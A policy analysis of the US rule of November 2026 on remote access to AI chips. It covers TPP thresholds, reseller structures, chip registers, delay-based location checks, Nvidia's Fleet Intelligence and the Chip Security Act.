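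The cost of checking depends mainly on how many customers the rule covers. Tracing the owners of every start-up that rents eight chips for a weekend would be expensive, and officials would learn little from it. But few customers rent 5,000 chips for three years. If lawyers charged $100,000 to investigate the company behind the Osaka contract, their fee would be less than 0.1% of one year's revenue from the contract. A rule that covered only large rentals would need to count related orders together, because a customer could otherwise split one large rental among ten resellers to stay under the threshold.

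Customers have legitimate reasons for privacy. Ishihara said that Datasection's contracts go through a partner to protect client data, and a company may not want competitors to know how much computing power it is renting. But checking a customer's identity and ownership doesn't require reading its code or training data. The reseller could also give customers' names to an independent auditor or a regulator instead of the data centre, to keep the data centre from approaching those customers directly.

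Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026) warns that EU data protection law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may prohibit companies from obtaining the ownership data that BIS wants. The warning concerns the 50% rule for listed companies, but a cloud provider tracing a customer's owners would face a similar problem. The EU law protects information about people, so it should restrict naming a corporate parent less than naming its individual shareholders. A Chinese ban on cooperation would be harder to work around, and the provider might have to refuse the customer.

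Some business would then go elsewhere. If only American cloud companies had to identify users, a Chinese customer could go to Indosat instead. Attaching that requirement to the chips would avoid this, because foreign cloud companies also need Nvidia's products. The customer's main alternative would be Chinese hardware, which Tencent says it already uses for most of its cloud business. Training is harder to move, but Tencent expects the restrictions to speed up the development of Chinese chips.

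In November 2026 the provider Datasection cut its annual revenue forecast by 89.3%, from 162.2 billion yen to 17.3 billion, but the US rule can't explain the whole cut. UDN's *美擴大AI管制 日本新雲端龍頭踩雷 台鏈恐受波及* connected it with reports of cancelled Chinese orders, while the company blamed delays at its data centres and slow progress on other projects. Datasection's August notice shows that about half of the lost revenue came from the contract it had already left, three months before the US rule. The company had expected new orders to replace that revenue, so the rule may still have added to the shortfall.

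Nvidia has reportedly set its own commercial limit. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*, since the summer of 2026 it has told foreign cloud companies that they must earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China to get new supplies. A provider in Singapore said strict enforcement would "definitely hurt business". The limit also depends on identifying the customers behind resellers. If Nvidia counted only direct customers, all of Datasection's revenue from NowNaw would count as Japanese, even if Tencent used every chip.

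## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to AI chips

The Jakarta and Osaka contracts were possible because US rules controlled the sale of AI chips but, as most lawyers read them, not the renting of their computing power. This changed on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The rule still regulates the supply of chips. A company that supplies advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States needs a licence if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. To find out, the supplier has to ask the data centre about its customers, and the data centre may have to ask its resellers about theirs.

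The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule as an interim final rule, so companies have to comply during the public comment period. Comments close on 19 January 2027. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). WilmerHale considers it unusual for BIS to credit them and takes this as a sign that government departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

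### When a supplier needs a licence

The new requirement, section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, applies to advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. The covered customers are companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, and companies anywhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places, such as a Singapore subsidiary of a Hangzhou group.

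The rule also covers indirect access, so renting through a reseller such as NowNaw makes no legal difference if the supplier knows who the end user is. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's guide, the rule also covers customers elsewhere that train models for covered companies or provide models to them. For example, a Thai company might rent 800 H100s, train a model and deliver it to a client in Shanghai. Only the Thai company would log in and pay the data centre, which would normally never see the contract or bank transfer that names the client.

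BIS will consider licence applications case by case. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) interprets this as openness to granting licences, but notes that BIS has not said which factors it will weigh. BIS says it is worried that covered companies could use large amounts of computing power to build models that help with weapons, cyber-espionage or disinformation.

The licence requirement continues after delivery. If a data centre in Japan installs its chips for Japanese customers and later rents a large share to a Chinese group, BIS treats the new use as a transfer of the hardware within the country, even though the chips haven't moved, and the owner or operator needs a licence. This applies even if the company now holding the chips had no part in the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers that ship without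 a licence must warn their buyers about this in writing, so a data centre can't easily claim later that it didn't know.

### 758 chips

The threshold is more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the combined processing performance of the chips that covered companies can use. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832, and

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96,

so the 758th chip takes a data centre over the line. Newer chips reach it sooner, as estimates in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) show.

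| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to pass the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

If each rack has the TPP of a B200 rack, the 32 racks in Jakarta provide about 83 million TPP, almost seven times the threshold. The 5,000 B200s planned for Osaka would provide 180 million TPP, fifteen times the threshold.

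WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, comparing it with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden-era permit system that the Trump administration never enforced and has now formally repealed. That rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. But its limit counted every chip the customer received, while the new one counts only capacity provided to covered companies, so a data centre with 100,000 H100s and no such customers counts as zero. The threshold also isn't low in dollar terms, since renting 334 B200s at the Osaka price would cost about $9 million a year, and few customers rent that much.

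A more serious weakness is that TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how much computing power a customer can use at any moment but not how much it uses over time. A Chinese company that rents 750 H100s for three years stays below the threshold and gets up to 19.7 million chip-hours, while one that rents 800 for a weekend exceeds it with only 38,400. A developer willing to train its model more slowly could do a lot of training without anyone needing a licence.

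### Four resellers and one Chinese parent

Suppose four Singapore resellers each rent 250 H100s to a different affiliate of one Chinese group. Each reseller provides 3,958,000 TPP (250 × 15,832), about a third of the threshold, but together they provide 15,832,000 TPP, well over it. Whether the supplier needs a licence depends on where the chips are and how the sites are connected.

| Location of the 1,000 chips | TPP that counts together | Over the threshold? |
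|---|---|---|
| One data centre | 15,832,000 | Yes |
| Four linked data centres | 15,832,000 | Yes |
| Two linked data centres and two separate ones | 7,916,000 at the linked pair, 3,958,000 at each of the others | No |
| Four unlinked data centres | 3,958,000 at each | No |

The rule counts the access that a data centre provides at a single site, however many contracts cover it. WilmerHale refers to the access that covered companies receive at the site, which would put unrelated Chinese groups in one total, while Katten advises data centres to keep a separate total for each customer group. The four affiliates exceed the threshold on either reading because they have the same parent. If the resellers served four unrelated Chinese companies, only WilmerHale's reading would require a licence.

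It would be risky for a corporate group to rely on the argument that each affiliate is a separate company with its own allowance of 12 million TPP. Any group could then multiply its allowance by registering more subsidiaries, and BIS says it wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

Data centres count as linked if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and a digital connection can be enough. Morrison Foerster suggest that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power they provide to covered customers from the rest. This is sensible legal advice, but it also shows how a large Chinese customer's computing could be spread over several sites. Splitting the training of one large model between sites makes it less efficient, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Answering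 users' questions with a finished model is much easier to divide, since each site can run its own copy.

Other parts of the rules may still apply to four unlinked sites. BIS says an older provision, section 744.23, already requires a licence if a covered company is the exclusive or primary remote user of a data centre, meaning it uses more than 50% of the total computing power. If one of the four sites has only 400 H100s, the affiliate's 250 make up 62.5% of them, and the supplier needs a licence despite the small number of chips. At a site with 1,000 H100s, the affiliate's share is 25%, so this provision doesn't require a licence. BIS can also send a company a letter requiring a licence for particular goods and customers.

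Even at one site, someone has to add up the four contracts. Each reseller knows about its own 250 chips and may believe that its customer is below the threshold. The data centre's operator sees four Singapore companies, and can add up the contracts only if each reseller names its customer and the customer's ultimate parent. If four unrelated operators run the sites, a chip supplier that sells to all of them might be the only company outside the Chinese group with enough records to notice the common parent.

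### What the supplier has to ask

Under a note to section 744.24, a supplier that wants to show it lacked knowledge should have obtained enough information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including checks on direct and indirect ownership. This expectation is wider than the licence test. For example, if a Hangzhou group spins off a Singapore company but keeps 40% of it, the Singapore company may no longer have a Chinese parent, but the supplier should still learn about the stake.

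If the data centre can't or won't answer, and the supplier doesn't resolve this warning sign before shipping, the rule presumes that the supplier knows the chips are going to a prohibited use. Resellers often have ordinary commercial reasons for not naming their customers, but withholding those names can now prevent the data centre from getting more chips.

The presumption works better against companies that refuse to answer than against those that lie. Company-1, the buyer in the Supermicro case, allegedly answered questions with false leases and replica servers. A dishonest data centre could likewise give its supplier a complete and plausible list of customers, while an honest one might refuse because its contracts promise confidentiality. The supplier would then have to stop selling to the honest data centre but could keep selling to the dishonest one if it found nothing suspicious in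 the list.

New contracts can fill much of the information gap that Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warn about. Katten recommend that these contracts prohibit resale to covered companies and let the data centre audit the customer, suspend access and end the contract. They also advise lenders to add similar conditions to loans secured on data centres. A bank that can demand repayment has some influence over a data centre that no longer needs to buy chips. For contracts already in force, BIS would have to decide whether an independent auditor's confirmation of who owns the customers resolves the warning sign.

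### Ninety days for existing customers

Data centres already providing covered companies with more than the threshold amount have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Indosat, for example, would need one by then to keep renting all 32 racks to INF Tech.

The rule is less clear about what happens to a data centre that misses the deadline. It mentions "future export restrictions", which could prevent the data centre from buying more chips or replacements. WilmerHale point out that BIS has not identified the existing prohibition that these licences would lift. The rule also doesn't explain what happens to a data centre that applies in time but is still waiting for a decision on 18 February, a question that Legal 500 expects companies to raise in their comments. This uncertainty is a fair objection, because a company with a three-year contract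 can't tell whether it should cut off a paying customer if BIS is slow to decide.

BIS also says the 50% test has applied since 2023, so some suppliers may have broken the law before the new rule existed. Lawyers considered the Jakarta sale lawful at the time, but on BIS's reading, Aivres may have needed a licence in 2024 if it knew that INF would use more than half of the data centre's computing power. BIS encourages companies that may have broken the licence requirement to report themselves.

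Morrison Foerster call BIS's statements about past deals contestable. BIS argues that the 2023 provision covered chips exported "for" a Chinese company, and that a company can benefit from a chip without taking delivery of it. That reading is possible, but BIS had said since 2009 that providing computing power was not subject to its rules, and companies had reason to rely on this. It would be hard to justify punishing a supplier for failing to predict in 2024 how BIS would read the provision in 2026.

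### The exception for recommendations

Covered companies may rent any amount of computing power to run a commercial recommender system without needing a licence. To qualify, the system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. Systems that generate new content don't qualify, so an online shop could use the exemption for a system that chooses which shoes to show a customer, but not for one that writes the shoes' descriptions.

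The supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much total processing performance (TPP) it gets and what checks the supplier has done. This may not be enough. According to BIS's summary, the licence requirement does not apply to recommender systems, but Katten note that, according to the preamble, data centres serving those systems will need a licence after 90 days.

The exception is also difficult to verify. Tencent runs social networks and develops language models, and the same chips can do both kinds of work. Suppose it rented 1,000 H100s to rank posts and switched them to training a language model every night. The customer's name, the amount of TPP and the ownership records would all remain correct, but the chips would no longer be used exclusively to rank posts. To detect the change, someone would have to measure what the chips were doing.

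### Five countries and the monthly reports

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the customer plans to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. It will consider how well the country controls its own exports and cooperates with American investigators when reviewing an application. It may add other countries, and it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

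Documents like those in the Earthmade case, which allegedly named users in Malaysia and Singapore, would now lead to a licence application, so an official could ask about the user before anything left the United States. Smugglers could instead name a user in a country that isn't on the list, but they would need a new cover story there, with an address and a plausible data centre.

Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States can still receive chips in the five countries without this licence. Their suppliers must report the shipments to BIS under section 743.10, by the first business day of the following month. Each report has to include the following, according to National Law Review (2026):

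- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the export classification, product name and product number
- the TPP, the quantity and the date

BIS can add up these reports to find how many chips an American cloud company has received in Malaysia, for example, and compare the total with the customs figures that Malaysia plans to collect. But the list does not include serial numbers, so if the reports show 10,000 chips and an inspector finds 10,000, some of them could still have come from another shipment.

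The exclusion applies only to the five-country requirement. An American cloud company in Malaysia that rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese group still exceeds the threshold in section 744.24. The Chinese group would not appear in the reports, because it receives no goods.

### What BIS can verify itself

BIS will depend mostly on companies to collect the evidence. It can demand a supplier's file on a data centre and compare it with other records. For example, if two server makers sell to the same data centre, BIS can ask both for the customer list they received. If the lists differ, at least one is wrong or out of date, but a match is weaker evidence than it appears because both lists came from the data centre.

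Officials can also visit, as they visited Megaspeed in June 2025. They could count the chips and ask to see contracts, bills and login records. For visits abroad, they generally need the local government's cooperation, and a foreign reseller may be in a different country from the machines.

The low threshold makes it hard for officials to decide which sites to visit. In 2025, BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres that use more than 10 megawatts. But exceeding the threshold with H100s takes only 95 eight-chip servers, which use about one megawatt before cooling. A room in an ordinary data centre could hold them, so officials can't find all the relevant sites by looking for large new buildings.

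BIS did not promise additional inspectors when it announced the rule. Suppose it could assign ten officials to these checks, and each check took one official two weeks, including preparing the visit, counting the chips and reading the contracts. Working 46 weeks a year, they could complete 230 checks. That might be enough to visit the largest data centres in the five countries, but not to repeat the visits whenever a reseller changed customers. The officials would do better to spend much of their time on sites that receive large deliveries and whose named customers seem too small to need so many chips.

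### The conditions for selling to China

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had taken a different approach to a group of less powerful chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed licences for selling these chips to China itself, under conditions that include a volume limit, outside testing and screening of remote users.

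A company's total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. A company that has shipped 400,000 chips for use in the United States can therefore send up to 200,000 to China and Macau. Compliance can be checked by comparing these two totals, as in mass balance accounting for biofuel. The chip maker has both figures in its sales records, and BIS can compare the figure for China and Macau with the licences it has issued.

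But the American total also depends on declarations. Hao Global told Lenovo that its first 60 boards, with up to 480 chips, were for a user in the United States. If the January policy had covered that type of chip, they would have counted as domestic sales and raised the limit for China by up to 240, even though the boards were on their way to Shenzhen. The increase is small, but the smuggled chips would also have been missing from the Chinese total.

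A laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the laboratory may not be controlled by a company from China or another covered country, and it must meet rules on qualifications and conflicts of interest. It may test a representative sample from a batch instead of every chip, as long as it chooses the sample itself.

The November rule does not require an independent check like the one in the January policy, under which a laboratory examines chips that any buyer could also test. The uncertain fact under the November rule is the user's identity, and the evidence for it comes from the data centre and its resellers, who earn money from that user. Requiring an independent auditor to examine a random sample of customer contracts would have been more useful here than the laboratory examination is for the chips.

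Both policies require the company that runs the servers to screen users. A Chinese buyer has to keep unauthorised outsiders from logging in, whereas a data centre in Osaka has to find out whether its own customers are Chinese.

### Does BIS have the power to do this?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind US export controls, gives BIS power over exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. BIS argues that the new rule is a "logical extension" of existing controls. Chinese companies already needed a licence to receive the chips, so it makes little sense to let them rent the same chips in a neighbouring country. The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026, which supports this argument because an exception of that size would greatly weaken the controls on sales.

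That is a good reason to have such a rule, but BIS may still need a new law to make one. In its 2009 opinion, BIS said that a provider of computing power is not the exporter when a customer exports the results. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, BIS used similar reasoning in a 2011 opinion to conclude that cloud companies did not need licences for foreign IT staff with access to customers' controlled data. In both opinions, BIS looked at what moved between countries and who sent it.

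BIS has a stronger case when a supplier ships new chips, because the shipment is plainly an export and BIS has long restricted exports based on what the buyer plans to do with the goods. Its case is weaker for chips already in a data centre. Nothing physical changes when the operator accepts a Chinese customer, so BIS has to describe the new use as a transfer of the hardware. A court might accept this, since the regulations already treat a change in a product's end use as a transfer, or it might decide that BIS is actually regulating a service.

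WilmerHale also points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it this power. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 law so that the government could restrict foreign adversaries' access to controlled technology through cloud services. It is unclear why BIS wanted the bill if it already had the authority. One answer is that an agency may ask Congress to remove a doubt about its authority without conceding that the doubt is justified.

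The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). It had not become law when BIS issued its rule in November. If the bill does not pass both chambers before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to start again.

The bill could matter even if the courts uphold the rule, because a law that controlled remote access itself could cover chips both abroad and in the United States. Section 744.24 covers exports and transfers abroad. As National Law Review points out, it therefore doesn't apply to computing power rented from an American data centre, where the chips have never left the country. A Chinese group that needs a licence for 758 H100s in Osaka could rent the same number in Virginia without one.

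## Chip registers and location checks

The monthly reports that suppliers send BIS under the November rule include quantities but no serial numbers, so BIS can't use them to follow a particular chip. It would need a chip register for that, which would list each chip's owner and location, like the registers governments keep for cars. Officials could then check the entries by sending inspectors or by measuring how quickly a chip responds to a signal.

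### What an entry contains

Each chip needs an identifier that is hard to copy. A printed serial number isn't enough, since even the replica servers in the Supermicro case allegedly had serial-number stickers. A better identifier is the secret key that Nvidia's chips contain and use to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature without learning the secret key. James Petrie, a specialist at the Future of Life Institute, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the secret key is on the chip itself, where it is very small and difficult to remove. If the maker recorded each chip's serial number and public key in a register at the factory, an inspector could later have a chip sign a message and use the signature to find its entry, even if its label was false.

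The entry would also name the owner, the owner's ultimate parent, the site and the company that runs the machine. Chips fail and go back for repair, so the register needs entries for repairs and scrapping too. Scrapping would need proof, because otherwise a smuggler could report a working chip as broken and send it abroad.

Suppose an Irish investment company owns a chip in a Malaysian data centre and sells it to a fund in Luxembourg, which later moves the chip to Thailand.

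| Field | Before the sale | After the sale on paper | After the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | No. 0417 | No. 0417 | No. 0417 |
| Owner | Investment company, Ireland | Fund, Luxembourg | Fund, Luxembourg |
| Site | Data centre, Malaysia | Data centre, Malaysia | Data centre, Thailand |
| Operator | Cloud company, Singapore | Cloud company, Singapore | Cloud company, Singapore |
| Who reports the change | – | Seller and buyer | Both data centres |

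The sale changes one line in the register while the chip stays in its rack, just as uranium stays at the conversion plant during a book transfer. The register would record the new owner only if the seller's and buyer's reports matched. The data centre could confirm that it still has chip 0417, but it knows little about the fund beyond what the two companies tell it. If the fund's ultimate parent has its headquarters in Hangzhou, the sale needs a US licence even though the chip has not moved.

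The companies could also keep the sale secret and leave the Irish company in the register. An inspector would then find the right chip in the right rack. Only the contract, the payment or the fund's accounts would show that the entry was wrong.

### Reporting to BIS or to other governments

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has proposed that companies notify BIS of large changes in the ownership or location of chips. This would spare a small firm from filing a form whenever it sold two old servers, but the unreported sales would gradually make the register unreliable. If 5% of chips changed hands each year in lots too small to report, about 19% of the entries would be out of date after four years. An inspector who couldn't find a chip wouldn't know whether somebody had smuggled it or sold it legally. A better rule would be to record every change and let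 small owners report theirs once a year.

An international register would instead let governments check each other. It would have to include chips inside the United States and China, and Chinese-made chips as well as Nvidia's. Each government would learn roughly how much computing power its rivals had and where, which many would regard as a military secret. CNAS's idea needs only an American rule and the cooperation of companies that want to keep buying American chips, so it could start much sooner.

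An American register could still be useful for a later treaty. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy), Avellar suggests that export controls offer a chance to test methods that international AI agreements might need. But other governments would have little reason to rely on a register that left out the chips in American data centres.

### How many chips to check

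Nobody could inspect every chip listed in a large register, but checking a random sample can be enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) includes random custody checks among its proposals. An inspector picks entries at random, and the owners have to show that they still have those chips.

If a share *p* of the registered chips is missing and the inspector checks *n* of them, then

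probability of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1% of the chips are missing and the inspector makes 300 checks, the chance of detecting at least one missing chip is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. For a 95% chance, the inspector needs about 3 ÷ *p* checks, where *p* is the fraction missing, so if 0.1% are missing, the inspector needs about 3,000. The table applies this to a register of one million chips.

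| Share missing | Chips missing | Checks needed for 95% | Chance of finding one with 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 29 | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10,000 | about 300 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | about 3,000 | 26% |
| 0.01% | 100 | about 30,000 | 3% |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the register. The same 300 checks work for one million chips or ten million, although 1% of ten million is 100,000 chips. Sampling is therefore well suited to finding large-scale smuggling. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025. If those had been among ten million registered chips, they would have made up 4.5%, and 66 random checks would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

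The calculation assumes that the register is complete. An inspector can't select a chip that nobody registered, so the maker, not the buyer, has to register chips before they leave the factory. The calculation also assumes that the inspector chooses which chips to check, can reach every chip, and can tell a real chip from a replica. If a company refuses to let the inspector check a chip, that chip has to count as missing. Otherwise, a company in Megaspeed's position could hide missing chips by refusing access.

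The owner also mustn't have time to prepare for an inspection. With a month's notice, a company could borrow chips from another site or bring back the missing ones. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, makes this point about the bill's "periodic" inspections in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, and notes that nuclear inspectors also make random visits. The comparison is fair, because the sampling formula gives no protection if the owner can move chips into place before the inspector arrives.

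The number of buildings is a bigger practical problem than the number of chips. Suppose the register lists 100 data centres of equal size, and one of them is empty. That building accounts for 1% of the registered chips, so a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But the sample would be spread over about 95 sites, and at two weeks per visit, checking them would take one official about four years. If BIS instead chose ten sites at random and checked 30 chips at each, it would have only a 10% chance of visiting the empty building.

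Avellar describes on-site inspections as effective but too costly for routine use. A cheaper option is for a company employee to carry a camera through the building while an auditor gives directions, but this is easier to fake, perhaps with AI-generated video. Avellar notes that no system exists for accrediting outside auditors to do this work for BIS. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar says even that would not give the agency all the resources it needs.

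### Measuring distance by delay

A chip that can sign messages can take part in a custody check without a visit. The signature identifies the chip, and the time its reply takes to arrive limits how far away it can be. This is called a delay-based or "ping-based" location check. GPS is a poor alternative because people can fake its signals and because the signals often fail to penetrate data centre walls.

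The check uses landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places. A server in Kuala Lumpur, for example, sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and sends back. The server checks the signature against the register and records how long the reply took. Because the number is new each time, the chip's owner can't prepare the answer in advance.

The signal has to travel to the chip and back, so

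maximum distance = signal speed × delay ÷ 2.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes 8 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 8 ÷ 2 = 800 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur. A cautious regulator would use the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometres per millisecond, because some radio links are faster than fibre. That raises the limit to 1,200 kilometres. Hainan, the island province in the far south of China, is about 1,900 kilometres away, so the chip isn't there or on the Chinese mainland. It might be in Singapore or Sumatra, though, and the regulator would need other landmarks to rule those out.

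The true distance is usually much shorter than the limit because cables don't run in straight lines, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to sign. If signing took 2 of the 8 milliseconds, the chip would be within 600 kilometres by fibre, but the landmark can't verify the signing time, so it should count all 8 milliseconds as travel time. It can also repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, since congestion only adds delay and no signal can travel faster than light.

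A smuggler couldn't make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Malaysia by placing a computer there to relay messages, because the signed reply would still have to come from Shenzhen. Slowing the reply wouldn't help either. A 40-millisecond reply puts the chip within 4,000 kilometres by fibre, an area that includes Malaysia and much of China, so the owner has failed to show that it is still in Malaysia. AI Frontiers notes that a suspiciously wide range of possible locations can itself be a warning of tampering. A slow reply could also come from a network fault, so someone would have to visit or check the network.

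To cheat, the smuggler would have to copy the secret key to a computer in Malaysia or make a chip sign messages that it never received. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, concedes that software checks are easier to deceive than tamper-proof hardware. It argues that the checks would still deter large projects, which would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. That argument is persuasive if smugglers have to extract the keys one at a time, but less so if a single software flaw lets them forge signatures for every chip of the same model.

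Earlier research cited by AI Frontiers indicates that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. A network concentrated around the main smuggling routes could be smaller, and its operators could rent servers from cloud companies. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration with Nvidia's H100s, which is good evidence that existing chips can sign and return the messages. Only a trial with thousands of chips in several countries could show how often ordinary network trouble causes a false alarm. Hanoi, for example, is roughly 150 kilometres from China, so a few extra milliseconds of delay there would make a check inconclusive.

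The method also needs the chip to be switched on and connected. Avellar points out that it reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. The method could have located the chips running in Megaspeed's data centres, but not those in the boxes that Nvidia was unable to open. Still, if 300 of a company's 1,000 registered chips haven't responded for six months, an inspector knows which ones to ask to see.

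BIS has accepted this kind of evidence in principle before. According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, BIS made one type of advance approval for foreign buyers depend on their ability to show that the chips had stayed in the intended country, and it named delay-based checks as a possible method.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that can show roughly where its chips are. It announced the software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 for customers with chips in several data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* says it can monitor thousands of chips and measure the health of each one. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the data could indicate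 which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether this could prevent smuggling.

Fleet Intelligence was at first optional for customers. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States would have to use it. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says "some" overseas providers will have to use it to verify which chips they have and where they are, for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery.

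The customer sees data about its own chips, and Nvidia can use the tool to verify the chips' identity and location when BIS carries out an audit. The emphasis on audits suggests that BIS will see the results on request rather than continuously. A feed straight from the chips to BIS would be better evidence, since Nvidia earns money from the customers it is checking.

The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone imported. Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalties for neoclouds that fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. It could refuse to sell them more chips, but that would matter little to a company that had already bought what it wanted. It is also unclear whether Nvidia would treat Indosat, which owns the racks in Jakarta, as a neocloud, since it is a telecoms company.

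The tool would be most useful combined with sales records. If Nvidia's partners have delivered 10,000 chips to a neocloud and Fleet Intelligence reports only 9,200, the neocloud has to explain the other 800 by serial number. Diverted chips would leave a gap between the two lists even if the smuggler never installed the software on them.

### The Chip Security Act

In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require some form of location check or inventory for exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 9 May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga and colleagues from both parties introduced a House version six days later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*.

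By early December the chip legislation was close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. On 3 December, shortly before opening the hearing with Jensen Huang, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach it to the bill, Eastland reported for Bloomberg. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill. People familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that the chip measures had changed little, so the text that Huizenga (2026) offered for the defence bill in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, is a reasonable guide to their content.

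That text would require exported AI chips for data centres to have a "chip security mechanism" that can verify whether someone has illegally diverted them to a country under a US arms embargo or another that Commerce names. Commerce could choose among several mechanisms and vary them by region and company:

- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- regular statements from an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for
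- delay-based checks with a trusted landmark server
- any other method that gives "significant confidence" that the chips have not gone to a prohibited country

A delay-based check provides much stronger evidence than a company's statement about its own chips, because the company can't easily fabricate the result. The company has an interest in what it declares, although the text allows such a statement only if the company has continuous control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal.

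Commerce would report to Congress on the possible mechanisms within 210 days, propose regulations within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year. If the bill became law in December 2026, exporters might not have to comply until December 2027. According to Rehman, the original bill allowed 180 days. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years, because Commerce would have two years to assess them and up to two more to require them.

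The June text is also weaker on reporting than the version the committee passed in March. In the March text, which Rehman quotes, the final rule "includes" a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of prohibited countries. In June, "includes" became "may include". If the final rule omits this duty, 500 chips could fail to respond to a landmark server, and the company that noticed might not have to tell anyone.

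The text would allow Commerce to create a register but wouldn't require one. Commerce "may" verify the ownership and location of exported chips, keep a record of each chip's location and current end user, and demand the necessary information from companies that design, make, sell, guard or distribute the chips. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), an August 2025 draft prepared for the previous year's defence bill, included similar powers. But it would also have required licence holders to report promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or had gone to the wrong user.

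Rehman wants the record to be compulsory because it would help current enforcement and any later treaty. Current enforcement alone justifies this, since without a complete list, officials could locate the chips that responded to a location check but wouldn't know how many others should have. But the requirements don't apply to chips in the United States, so even a compulsory record would provide only part of what an international register would need.

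### Is the check worth its risks and costs?

Chip companies have objected to location checks. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it harder to argue that tracking is impossible. Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, thought Nvidia could add delay-based checks with an update and little work.

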